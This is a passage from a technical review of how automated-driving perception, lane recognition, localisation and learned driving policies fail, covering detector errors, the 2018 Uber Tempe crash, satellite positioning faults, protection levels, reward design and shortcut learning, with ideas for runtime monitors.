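According to *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026), fog, rain and snow weaken the returning lidar pulses, scatter some of them back early as false points in the air, and leave fewer points on real objects. Radar is less affected. Beuck and colleagues report that in heavy snow in the K-Radar dataset, a radar detector reached an AP of 44.5 and a lidar detector 29.7. But they also describe a test on another dataset in which adding radar to lidar made detection worse in heavy rain. The researchers who ran that test blamed their simple way of combining the sensors.

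Fog, glare and darkness usually affect large parts of the image, so a monitor can detect them in the sensor data even when the bounding boxes look normal. Tesla's low-visibility crashes, discussed below with sensor monitoring, show that this matters outside the laboratory.

### Unfamiliar objects and unusual poses

A detector's designers choose the classes it should find, and training treats everything else as background. If deer appear in the training images without a label, the network learns to ignore them. If no deer appear, its response is unpredictable, and it may score a deer as background or as the nearest known class. Standard tests often don't count the miss, because nobody drew a box around the deer. Yatbaz and colleagues, for example, counted missed objects in only eight categories of road user.

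Detectors also fail on rare classes of objects. *FOMO-3D* (2026) compares a lidar-only detector with one that also uses large, general-purpose vision networks. In one NuScenes scene, the lidar-only detector missed a traffic cone and a construction vehicle. In another, it missed an adult and a construction worker and reported a bicycle that did not exist. The combined detector found all of these objects and rejected the bicycle, but in a third scene it reported the same construction workers several times. These are selected examples, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

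Detectors can also miss familiar objects in unfamiliar positions. Miller and colleagues tested their two detectors on 2,400 indoor images of books, bottles and cups that a person rotated in front of a robot. Faster R-CNN missed 37.5% of the objects, compared with 28.8% in COCO, and RetinaNet missed 48.5%, compared with 32.7%. In most of these misses, the detector scored the object as another class, so a monitor might receive a wrong or changing label, whereas a background error would give it nothing to check.

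*Beyond Overall Accuracy* found similar effects in street scenes. Detectors missed pedestrians more often when their legs were together than when they were apart, and more often from the side than from the front or back. People waiting at a crossing often stand with their legs together, and people crossing in front of a car are usually side-on to it. More training examples may not fully solve this, because the detectors missed pedestrians with straight elbows more often than those with bent elbows, even though straight elbows were three times as common in the data.

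### False detections

A false detection is a box where there is no object of the labeled class. A picture of a person on the side of a bus can contain the same visual features as a real person, and a shop window can reflect a passing car. Lidar easily distinguishes the picture from a real person because the picture's points lie on a flat surface. A reflection is harder to distinguish because a laser pulse that bounces off glass travels farther before it returns, so the lidar places a point behind the glass. Camera and lidar can therefore both detect an object that is not there. *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, by Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, notes that transparent objects also cause perception errors.

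Poor light makes false detections more common. In the test by Mahin and colleagues, 85% of YOLO11m's car boxes were correct on clear days and 69% at night. For Faster R-CNN, the figures were 48% and 18%. Raising the confidence cut-off could remove many of the false boxes, but the detector would then miss more cars.

Lidar detectors can confuse thin roadside objects with people. *TriBand-BEV* (2026) divides the lidar points into three height bands to reduce these errors, because a pedestrian usually appears in all three and a short pole in only one. Even so, its average precision for pedestrians seen from above was 59 on KITTI's easy cases and 47 on the hard ones.

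A false detection at least produces a bounding box, which a monitor can check against another sensor's data or earlier frames. But if the monitor mistakes a correct detection for a false one, the car may ignore a real person.

### Manipulated objects

An adversarial input can be a real object with an altered surface or shape. *OBJVanish* (2025) studies objects designed so that lidar detectors miss them even though the laser still hits them. In its supporting experiments, hiding a simulated pedestrian's head made six lidar detectors lose the pedestrian in 52.3% of cases on average, and hiding other body parts had a larger effect.

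A successful attack may leave the detector's output looking normal. Adding a second sensor that works on a different principle makes the attack harder, because an object shaped to fool lidar must also fool the camera or radar.

### A historical case: the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 with a driving system still in development and a human operator on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the system recorded and found that the system detected Herzberg but kept changing how it classified her.

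| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
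| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The system predicted an object's path from its class and its previous positions, but whenever the class changed, it ignored the previous positions. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the system repeatedly treated her as a newly detected object. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay where they were. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system never classified her as a pedestrian and was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

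The system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid the collision within its braking limits. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The operator, whom the design relied on in emergencies, had been looking down until about a second before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Volvo's own emergency braking could not help because it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving.

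Uber later changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its class changed, and removed the braking delay. The company replayed the recorded sensor data through the new version and reported that the software classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before that time. The new version included other changes, so the replay doesn't show how much each change contributed.

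A monitor for missed objects would have found none in the Tempe crash. One that tracked the object and counted how often its class changed could have raised an alarm by 2.7 seconds before impact. The car was then about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres within the system's own braking limits. But this is hindsight, and the crash record doesn't show how often the class changed for harmless objects, so a monitor that reacted to every change might have made the car brake constantly.

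### Signs that a monitor could use

The table lists the most direct sign of each failure. Most of these signs also occur when the detector is working correctly.

| Failure | Sign in the detector's output | Possible sign elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Occluded object | Often none; sometimes a track that ends suddenly | A few lidar points outside every box |
| Distant object | Often none; later, a track that starts too close | A radar return without a box |
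| Fog, rain or snow | Often none; fewer boxes than expected | Weak lidar returns, false points in the air, low image contrast |
| Glare or night | Often none; correct-looking boxes for the objects found | Very bright or dark areas in the image |
| Unfamiliar type of object | None if scored as background; otherwise a wrong or changing class | Lidar points outside every box, unusual internal activations |
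| Unusual pose or place | None, or a wrong or changing class | A difference between camera and lidar results |
| Crowded objects merged into one | One box where there should be two | A high-scoring box deleted as a duplicate |
| Reflection or picture | A box for an object that is not there | A flat surface in the lidar data; for some reflections, none |
| Manipulated object | Possibly none | Disagreement with a sensor that the manipulation does not affect |

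## Listing the ways lane recognition and localisation fail

A car that detects every road user can still leave its lane if it misreads the markings or miscalculates its own position. A neural network usually reads the markings, but position errors often have causes other than neural networks, such as blocked satellite signals or the limits of conventional geometry software, so they need different monitors.

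### How a network outputs lane lines

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes five designs for finding lane lines in a camera image. A network can label every pixel that belongs to a line, find key points and join them up, adjust preset lines until they fit, or pick the most likely position of each line in every row of pixels. It can also output the coefficients of a curve. The formula a + bx + cx² + dx³, where x is the distance ahead, describes a whole line with four numbers.

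An online mapping network draws a small map of the road around the car. It converts features from several cameras, and sometimes the lidar, into a top-down grid, then outputs a set of map elements. Each element has a class, such as lane divider, pedestrian crossing or road boundary, and an ordered list of points that traces its shape.

Researchers usually compare a predicted line with the true one by their Chamfer distance, which is the average gap between two sets of points. Hubbertz, Han and Meisen (2026), in *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping*, define it for predicted points P and true points Q as

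d(P, Q) = ½ × (average distance from each point in P to the nearest point in Q + average distance from each point in Q to the nearest point in P).

Suppose the true line has points 0, 10 and 20 metres ahead of the car, and the predicted points lie 0.1, 0.5 and 1.2 metres to the right of them. Both averages are 0.6 metres, so the Chamfer distance is 0.6 metres. Most studies count a predicted line as correct if this distance is below a threshold. They calculate average precision at thresholds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres and average the results over all classes to get mean average precision (mAP). This predicted line fails at 0.5 metres but passes at the other two thresholds, although its far end is 1.2 metres out of place.

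Chamfer distance also ignores the order of the points. If the network joined the same three points in the order near, far, middle, the line would double back on itself, but the Chamfer distance would still be 0.6 metres. Hubbertz and colleagues therefore also use the Fréchet distance, which follows both lines from start to finish and takes the largest gap along the way. The Fréchet distance is 1.2 metres for the correctly ordered line and about 10 metres for the one that doubles back.

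Errors of half a metre are common. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) measured an average Chamfer distance of 0.50 metres for the LaneSegNet network, excluding lanes it missed entirely. A later section covers the paper's monitors.

### Worn and low-contrast markings

Lane keeping assist steers a car along its lane while a driver supervises. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, analysed recordings of these systems on real roads. On straight roads with clear markings, the cars stayed within 0.2 metres of the lane centre. Faded markings, low contrast between paint and road, and sharp curves were the strongest single factors in failures. On a pale road with white lines, one car drifted 0.4 metres to the right and then 0.8 metres to the left while a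 large truck was passing on the left. The driver had to take over.

Some failures were not caused by misreading the lane lines. A Hyundai Ioniq 5 drifted 0.4 metres where two lanes merged, even though it was detecting the lines clearly. Wang and colleagues attribute the drift to the car's planning. In a sharp left-hand bend the same model ran 1.2 metres wide, probably because a built-in steering limit kept it from turning quickly enough. A monitor that checked only the lane lines would have missed both failures.

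Many cars already have a crude monitor for lane recognition, a dashboard symbol that shows whether the system detects the lines. In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested how far drivers can trust it, using 39,800 seconds of mostly difficult driving in 13 Toyota (including Lexus), Hyundai and Honda models. A second camera in each car ran openpilot, an open-source driving system that reports its confidence in the lane lines. That confidence was low in 8% of the seconds with clear markings, 13% with faded ones, 18% with low-contrast ones and 24% with partly hidden ones. The differences were no longer statistically significant after Yang and colleagues adjusted for speed, lighting and other conditions, so the state of the paint may not be the main cause of the low confidence.

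Because nobody had recorded when the markings were hard to see, Yang and colleagues estimated this from the pattern of agreement among the dashboard status, openpilot's confidence and hard steering by the driver. By that estimate, the status had a recall of 47% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, counting seconds rather than frames. Recall was 79% for Honda, 46% for Toyota and 44% for Hyundai. The estimate assumes that errors in the three signals are independent. If the car's camera and openpilot's camera tend to fail on the same markings, the true recall is probably lower.

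In half of the periods when openpilot's confidence stayed low for at least two seconds, the dashboard status never changed, and in the rest it typically changed at once. The missed warnings mattered most when the driver was not steering. The car's side-to-side variation over the next three seconds was then about 60% larger than when both systems detected the lane.

Lidar can pick out lane paint because the paint reflects laser light more strongly than the road does. The lidar method in *Pandar128 dataset for lane line detection* (2025) worked in glare and poor light. It traced lines up to 40 metres ahead, a distance a car covers in 1.4 seconds at 65 miles per hour, or 25 metres in bad weather. It failed on some worn or missing markings, so lidar is better for catching errors caused by glare than errors caused by worn paint.

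### Temporary and conflicting markings

At road works, cones may shift a lane sideways while the old painted lines remain visible. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI models understand driving rules in different countries, includes such a scene, and the correct response is to follow the temporary markings. A network that locates every painted line to the centimetre can therefore still guide the car into the wrong lane.

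Hand-written software has trouble with road works too. *WZPlanner* (Sahu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a geometric rule that groups cones into barriers. The rule can join cones on opposite sides of the road into one barrier, which makes an open lane appear blocked. Another system switches between following the stored map, the painted lines and the cones, so it depends on choosing the right one.

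Sahu and colleagues trained a network specifically for road works and tested it in a driving simulator, where the score combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and other offences. Over 211 routes, it scored 63.0 out of 100 with a camera and 64.4 with a camera and lidar. Two general driving networks scored 59.3 and 26.1. The specially trained network did slightly better than the better general one, but all the networks made many errors.

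Road authorities can make the task easier. According to *SAGE* (2026), US guidance recommends placing signs consistently and keeping markings continuous where lanes shift. *SAGE* also cites a Waymo recall over cars misreading temporary traffic control. A later section covers robotaxis that entered closed lanes.

### Shadows, reflections and road surfaces

A sealed crack or the shadow of a railing can look like a lane line. Zhang and colleagues built simulated scenes with and without 14 kinds of misleading pattern, then tested seven lane-detection networks on them. The table gives the average fall, in percentage points, on two measures. Point accuracy is the share of lane points the network places within 20 pixels of their true positions. The F1 score combines the share of predicted lines that are correct with the share of true lines found.

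| Pattern | Fall in point accuracy | Fall in F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Shadows of fences, rails, wires and streetlights | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| Reflections of sunlight, streetlights and vehicles | 6.9 | 13.4 |
| Vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians hiding the lines | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Cracks, repairs, tyre marks and guard rails | 2.6 | 3.9 |

The severity of a pattern mattered more than its kind. The mildest versions lowered the F1 score by 6.9 points on average, and the most severe lowered it by 33.9.

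Damaged surfaces had the smallest effect on these scores, but they caused serious errors when a system was steering. In closed-loop tests with openpilot, the simulated car drifted more than 0.285 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds in 92% of the frames with road damage, and tyre marks led it into a wall. Image scores average over many separate pictures, so they don't measure how steering on one mistake changes what the camera sees next. Zhang and colleagues made the tests deliberately hard by choosing the scenes and starting the car only 5 to 10 metres before each pattern.

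A small robot on a tabletop road completed 32 of 40 runs without misleading patterns and 9 of 40 with them. This confirms that such errors also occur outside a simulator, but it can't be used to estimate their rate in real cars, because the robot moved at 0.2 metres per second and used only a camera.

A deliberate change to the road surface, such as the painted black lines mentioned earlier, may cover only a small part of the image, so a monitor that checks overall image quality could miss it. A stored map or the paths of other vehicles may expose the false line, because the painted surface does not change them.

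### Unfamiliar places and road layouts

Test scores for online mapping networks are often too high, because researchers test the networks on streets that also appear in the training data. In the standard split of the NuScenes driving dataset, about 80% of the test frames lie within five metres of a training frame. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) retrained several networks with the training and test areas kept apart. Their mean average precision (mAP) fell by an average of more than 35 points on NuScenes and more than 12 on Argoverse 2, another driving dataset.

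Hubbertz and colleagues found the same effect with a network called MapTRv2, whose mAP on NuScenes fell from 61.0 to 25.0. To separate the effect of a new place from that of a new road shape, they compared test frames with equally familiar road shapes. The typical error was 25% larger in frames taken more than five metres from any training frame. The network had apparently memorised some details of particular streets.

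Unfamiliar road layouts can reduce accuracy more than unfamiliar places. On Argoverse 2, MapTRv2 scored 64.0 with the standard split between training and test data, and 49.5 or 57.6 with two splits that took the training and test data from separate areas. It scored 34.1 when Hubbertz and colleagues made the road shapes in the test set as different as possible from those in the training set. Repeated examples of the same layouts added little. Removing about a fifth of the NuScenes training frames, all with nearly duplicate road shapes, raised mAP slightly, from 61.0 to 61.6.

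Memorisation can also hide differences between networks. *MapLightning* (2026) beats the older MapTracker by 5.5 points on NuScenes when the training and test areas are separate, but by only 1.6 with the standard division. A monitor can allow for memorisation without examining the network, because a car usually knows which street it is on and the monitor can flag streets that are missing from the training data.

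A failed camera can harm lane recognition as much as an unfamiliar street does. *ReSMap* (2026) found that MapTracker lost 46% of its mAP without one front camera and 78% without three. The *ReSMap* network, which also uses satellite images, lost 3% and 8%. Satellite images don't depend on the car's cameras, but they can't show road works that began after they were taken.

### How a car works out its position

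A satellite receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from several satellites, converts the times into distances and finds the position that fits them best. Light travels about 3 metres in 10 nanoseconds, so a timing error of that size makes a distance wrong by about 3 metres. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Houts and colleagues, 2019) reports that GPS is accurate to between 1 and 5 metres under an open sky. Correction signals can improve on this, but uncorrected GPS cannot reliably place a car within a lane.

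Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, and software adds up the measurements to work out how far the car has moved. The sensors need no outside signal, but their errors accumulate. If an accelerometer reads 0.01 metres per second squared too high, the estimated position is wrong by ½ × 0.01 × 60² = 18 metres after one minute.

Map matching corrects this drift. With lidar, the software shifts and rotates the latest sweep to find the position where its points best fit the stored map. It then combines the result with the other position data, giving more weight to sources with lower estimated error.

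Localisation is mostly done by classical software, in which engineers wrote the equations and can trace a failure to a physical or geometric cause. Neural networks may recognise the lane lines or signs that the software compares with the map, and their errors then carry over into the car's estimated position.

Position errors can in turn make the networks less accurate. *SATMapTR* (2025) describes an online mapping network that uses the car's position to align satellite images with the camera view. Random position errors of about 0.2 metres lowered the network's mAP from 73.8 to 72.0, and adding heading errors of about one degree lowered it further to 69.6.

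### Reflected and false satellite signals

Between tall buildings, a satellite signal may bounce off a wall before it reaches the car. If the detour adds 20 metres, the receiver overestimates its distance from that satellite by 20 metres and miscalculates the car's position. Inertial sensors can expose a sudden jump in position, but a slow drift is harder to detect. A transmitter that imitates several satellites is more dangerous, because its signals can be fully consistent with one another and still give the wrong position.

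*Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (2026) describes a monitor for such streets. One of its checks compares a position based on satellites alone with one that also uses inertial data, and raises a warning if they differ too much. The designers treat this check only as a supplement, because both positions depend on the same satellite signals and a reflection could shift both in the same direction.

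### Tunnels and places that look alike

Satellite signals don't reach into a tunnel. Smooth walls can also make lidar matching fail, with no neural network involved. *Degeneracy-Orthogonal Geometric Constraints for LiDAR SLAM* (2026) explains that the walls run parallel to the direction of travel, so lidar matching can locate the car from side to side but not along the tunnel. If the software slides the lidar points 5 metres forward, they still lie on the walls and fit just as well.

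*FMCW-LIO* (2026) tested several lidar systems that track movement from one sweep to the next, without a stored map. The conventional ones failed in most of the four tunnel recordings. A system whose lidar also measures speed finished a 1.7-kilometre round trip with an error of 2 centimetres. On a round trip, errors on the way out could partly cancel those on the way back, so the position halfway may have been less accurate.

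Software can detect this problem by shifting the estimated position in each direction and measuring how quickly the fit gets worse. If a shift along the tunnel barely changes the fit, the lidar provides no useful position in that direction. *Degeneracy-Resilient Teach and Repeat for Geometrically Challenging Environments Using FMCW Lidar* (2026) tested navigation with and without such a check on routes with few features. The versions without it consistently failed to finish.

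The same check can miss an error when two places look alike. Suppose a car park has identical pillars every 8 metres. The lidar points fit the map well at the true position and almost as well 8 metres farther along, but a small shift from either position makes the fit much worse. The position estimate therefore appears precise even when it is 8 metres off. A safer method keeps both positions as candidates until a distinctive landmark or another sensor rules one out.

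### Maps that have gone out of date

An outdated map can cause an error even when the car's position is correct. Suppose road works move a lane 1.5 metres to the left. A car that knows its position to within 5 centimetres and follows the old map will drive about 1.5 metres from the centre of the new lane. Changes to buildings or barriers can also cause errors in map matching, although the remaining landmarks may be enough to keep it accurate.

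A monitor can compare the stored lanes with the ones the network detects. If they differ, at least one set is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. The road may have changed, or the network may have mistaken a tyre mark for a line. The car needs further evidence, such as cones or the paths of other vehicles, to choose safely between them.

### Protection levels and alert limits

*Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026), a survey, traces a well-developed method for handling uncertain positions to aviation's rules for satellite navigation. The positioning system continuously calculates a protection level, a bound that its position error should almost never exceed. Engineers set an alert limit, the largest bound that is safe for the task. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the system raises an alarm.

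Reid and colleagues worked out how rarely the true error may exceed the bound without an alarm:

1. They aimed for 2 fatal crashes per 10 billion miles, close to the record of US commercial aviation.
2. They assumed that one failure in 100 causes a fatal crash, which allows 2 failures per 100 million miles. Half of these go to the vehicle's hardware and half to the driving system.
3. They gave localisation a tenth of the driving system's share, or 1 failure per billion miles.
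4. At ordinary road speeds, this is roughly 1 failure per 100 million hours.

If position errors follow a normal distribution, an error this rare is 5.73 standard deviations from the average, while 95% of errors fall within 1.96. So 95% of errors must be smaller than about a third of the alert limit. For US freeways, Reid and colleagues set a sideways alert limit of 0.57 metres, so 95% of errors must be below 0.57 × 1.96 / 5.73 ≈ 0.20 metres. For local streets, the figures are 0.29 and 0.10 metres. By comparison, an aircraft landing on instruments has a vertical alert limit of 5 metres.

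Real errors may not follow a normal distribution. Reflected signals can make large errors much more common than the formula predicts, which makes the protection level too small. Satellite monitors therefore recalculate the position without particular signals. If the position changes too much, the monitor flags a possible fault, and the protection level has to cover any fault too small for this test to detect. The guarantee weakens if more signals fail together than the engineers allowed for, as may happen in a street lined with tall buildings.

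Other sensors need their own methods. *Safety-Critical LiDAR-Inertial Odometry with On-Manifold Deterministic Protection Level* (2026) calculates a bound on position error from lidar and inertial data, and in tests on mobile robots the true position fell within the bound every time. This is encouraging but far from proof, because by the rule of three, showing a rate below 1 failure per 100 million hours would take about 300 million hours without a failure. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026), a proposal for positioning in road tunnels, therefore calls its bound only a "candidate" until tests show how often it holds.

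The method also depends on knowing how the errors behave. Engineers can use physics to model the noise in a satellite signal, but they have no comparable model of a lane network's errors, such as mistaking a shadow for a line.

### Sharing the space in a lane

A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has (3.6 − 1.9) / 2 = 0.85 metres of space on each side. Errors in position, map and control use up this space. Suppose engineers reserve 0.30 metres for control, which is more than the 0.2 metres that Wang and colleagues measured in good conditions, and 0.15 metres for the map. That leaves an alert limit for position of 0.85 − 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.40 metres. The table shows how the alarm behaves.

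| Protection level | Actual position error | Alarm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 0.10 m | No | The car is safely in its lane |
| 0.60 m | 0.10 m | Yes | The position is good, but the system can't guarantee it |
| 0.25 m | 0.35 m | No | The bound is wrong, but the car stays in its lane |
| 0.25 m | 0.55 m | No | The bound is wrong, and the car may cross the line |

Subtracting the shares assumes that all three errors can reach their limits at once and in the same direction. If the errors are independent, engineers can subtract squares instead, which leaves √(0.85² − 0.30² − 0.15²) ≈ 0.78 metres for position. The larger limit raises fewer alarms but is riskier if one cause, such as a sharp bend, increases several errors together.

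Designers also divide the space differently. *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) gives equal shares to the map and the live position, and concludes that each must be accurate to about 8 centimetres 95% of the time for lane keeping on local roads. *Operational requirements for localization in autonomous vehicles* (2023) argues that the limit should depend on what lies beyond the lane line, since drifting onto an empty shoulder is less dangerous than drifting into another lane.

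A protection level covers only the position error. In the road-works example, the map was wrong by 1.5 metres, but the protection level could stay at 0.25 metres without triggering an alarm. The Ioniq 5 that ran 1.2 metres wide in a bend exceeded the 0.85-metre allowance through control error alone. A car therefore also needs to check the map against the road, and its actual path against the planned one.

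## Listing the ways learned driving policies fail

Even when perception is correct, a car can crash because its driving policy chooses the wrong path or speed. In one simulator test in *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a driving network called TransFuser++ detected a vehicle blocking the road but planned to continue at full speed, and the car hit it. A monitor for missed objects would not have raised an alarm, because the network had detected the vehicle. The paper records many similar crashes.

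### How a policy learns to drive

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy human drivers. Each training example pairs a state with an action. The state is the information available to the car, such as camera images, its speed and the route instruction. The action records what the human driver did next, for example as a steering angle or as the path driven over the next few seconds. Training adjusts the network until its actions are close to the human ones.

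Reinforcement learning has no human answer to copy. The policy tries actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Training then makes actions that lead to a high total reward more likely. For rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the total is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. If γ is 0.9, a penalty of 10 for a crash five steps later counts as 10 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 5.9 now.

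*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) used a simple driving task. A simulated car on a three-lane motorway receives 15 numbers describing its own motion and that of nearby vehicles. At each step it moves left, moves right, accelerates, brakes or does nothing. It loses 10 points for a collision and gains up to 0.4 for driving fast and 0.1 for staying in the right-hand lane. Each run, called an episode, ends after 30 steps or at a collision.

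A policy that learns by trial and error crashes often, so developers train it in simulation. According to *OPTED* (2026), this takes a lot of computation for camera-based policies because they need a huge number of trial steps and the simulator has to draw new camera images for each one. *DriveZero* (2026) avoids most of this drawing by first training a policy on the positions and speeds of road users, in simulations built from recorded traffic. It then uses that policy to build a planner that needs only cameras.

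### Where developers use reinforcement learning

Waymo, Tesla and Pony.ai all combine imitation of human driving with reinforcement learning. Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of human driving. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company now also trains its driving network by reinforcement learning in simulation, using a separate network, the Critic, to evaluate the driving.

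Tesla's *Article 39*, a page about regulatory approval, describes the core of Full Self-Driving as a network that imitates good human driving. Reinforcement learning is a further stage, which Tesla upgraded in version 14.3, according to the release notes in Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions*. In the notes, Tesla credits the upgrade with improvements "in a wide variety of driving scenarios" but gives no figures.

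*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how NVIDIA applied reinforcement learning to a driving model after its main training and demonstrated the result on a real car. This kind of fine-tuning is also common in research. *CLEAR* (2026) keeps the path proposed by an existing end-to-end driving model and uses reinforcement learning only to train a policy that corrects it. This policy shifts the path left or right at fixed distances ahead and adjusts the target speed.

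*Learning from Mistakes* (2026) points out two difficulties with fine-tuning. A policy trained only on fixed recordings never experiences the results of its own actions, and trial and error in a real environment is dangerous and costly. The paper's method lets the policy drive until an expert takes over, then rebuilds the scenes of those takeovers in simulation so that the policy can practise them safely.

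### Small errors that compound

If a policy steers one degree too far to the right at 15 metres per second, the car drifts sideways by 0.26 metres every second. After three seconds it is 0.79 metres off centre, which is nearly all of the 0.85-metre margin in the earlier lane example. Careful drivers rarely drift this far, so recordings of them contain few examples of how to recover. The policy becomes more likely to make another error, which takes the car even further from the situations in the policy's training data.

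Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such errors can grow with the square of the driving time. Let e be the policy's error rate in situations that the human driver reached, T the number of steps, and 1 the highest possible cost of a step. A simple way to see the limit is:

1. The chance of at least one error in T steps is at most eT.
2. After the first error, the policy might do everything wrong, which would cost at most T.
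3. The average extra cost, compared with the human driver, is therefore at most eT × T = eT².

With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the limit is 10. If errors did not compound, the expected number of errors would be 0.1. Doubling the drive to 200 steps raises the limit to 40, but the expected number without compounding rises only to 0.2.

This is a worst case, but mistakes can compound this way. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a task in which each answer depends on the previous one, and its formula for that task gives about 4.7 expected mistakes at the same error rate and length. Driving is usually more forgiving, because a car that has drifted a little can steer back.

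Ross and colleagues also proved that the extra cost is at most ueT if the policy's error rate is e in the situations it gets itself into, and if no single mistake adds more than u to the cost when the expert drives from then on. If u is 3, the limit in the example falls from 10 to 0.3.

Their training method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), is meant to meet the first condition. The learned policy drives, an expert labels each situation it reaches with the correct action, and engineers retrain the policy on all the examples collected so far. They repeat this several times. Ross and colleagues tested the method on video games, where mistakes are harmless. For driving, *OPTED* replaces the human expert with a teacher policy that doesn't need camera images, so the simulator has fewer images to draw.

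Open-loop tests can miss compounding errors. The policy plans a path for each moment of a recording, but its plans don't change what happens next in the recording. *Lao Siji* (2026) reports that some planners score close to humans on these tests, but that the scores only weakly reflect how well the planners drive in a closed loop. The paper also reports that openpilot, the open-source driving system used in the lane-marking studies, had 2.5 to 3.8 times as many sideways failures as front collisions before closed-loop training. Compounding errors only partly explain this, because openpilot also could not turn at intersections.

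A monitor that checks each steering command separately may accept every one while the car drifts out of its lane. It also needs to track their accumulated effect, such as the car's distance from the lane centre.

### Rewards that leave something out

Reinforcement learning optimizes a policy only for what its reward measures. The motorway reward used by Zolfagharian and colleagues does not include the distance to the vehicle in front, so a car that follows half a second behind a truck receives the same reward as one that stays two seconds behind, unless it crashes.

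The balance between rewards can also be wrong. Before discounting and the final rescaling of rewards, a car in the right-hand lane at full speed earns 0.5 per step, or 15 over 30 steps. If it crashes on the last step, it loses 10 and finishes with 5. A car that stays in the same lane but drives too slowly to earn the speed reward finishes safely with 3. If traffic made fast driving impossible without a late crash, the car would earn more by crashing than by driving slowly and safely.

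Developers add terms to the reward when they find such gaps. Tesla says in its notes for version 14.3 that it improved the handling of small animals partly by "adding rewards for better proactive safety". A small animal does little damage to a car, so a reward based mainly on serious collisions might barely penalize hitting one. Tesla does not publish its reward, so outsiders can't check what else it omits.

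A reward error can also cause a monitor to miss unsafe driving. A monitor that uses the policy's own estimate of future reward will rate close following as safe, because that estimate is based on the same faulty reward. An independent rule, such as a minimum following distance, doesn't have this weakness.

### Gaps between the simulator and the road

A policy can learn to depend on features of the simulator. If simulated drivers always brake when the car cuts in front of them, reinforcement learning will favour cutting in. In replayed recordings, the other vehicles don't react to the car at all, so Waymo considers replay insufficient.

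Simulated sensor data has become much more realistic. Waymo (2026) describes a generative model that produces matching camera and lidar data, so engineers can start from a real event and simulate a continuation that never happened. However, the other drivers in the simulation can still behave unrealistically, even when the images look real.

The robotaxi developer Waabi measures the gap between simulation and reality by comparing how its system drives in matched real and simulated tests. According to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Waabi gave its own simulator a realism score of 99.7%, and other companies don't share similar measurements. The method is sensible, but it requires a real version of each test, and the most dangerous situations, where simulation is most useful, are the hardest to recreate on a road.

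### Planners that barely use the camera

Shortcut learning means a network gets the right answers in training by relying on a clue that won't be reliable later. In driving, a common clue is the car's own motion. Cars mostly continue at about the same speed and direction, so a planner can score well on recordings by predicting that the car will keep doing what it is doing. Advani and colleagues cite AD-MLP, a planner that achieved competitive scores on nuScenes using only the car's own motion.

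A policy trained on recordings of human driving can learn to repeat its previous action, a shortcut that fails when the policy takes control. In a recording, a human who has noticed a pedestrian may already be braking, so the policy can infer from the falling speed that it should brake. When the policy drives, the speed falls only if the policy itself decides to brake, so a policy that relies on the shortcut may never start braking. Researchers call this the copycat problem, and KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) names it as one of two key challenges in training driving policies. The other is target point bias, in which the policy steers too directly towards the next point on its navigation route.

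He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, looked for such shortcuts in Impromptu-VLA, a model that combines image and language processing with driving. The model receives one front camera image and a text description of the car's motion over the past three seconds. The researchers removed the image, replaced it with random noise, reduced its detail or scrambled its parts, and measured how performance changed.

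Some of these changes had little effect, while others greatly affected safety. The effects also differed between open-loop tests on NuScenes and closed-loop tests in a simulator, so a planner can appear to rely on its camera in one test but hardly at all in another. The same method would suit other planners, but engineers would have to use it before release because it alters the car's sensor input.

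### Familiar routes and matched unusual ones

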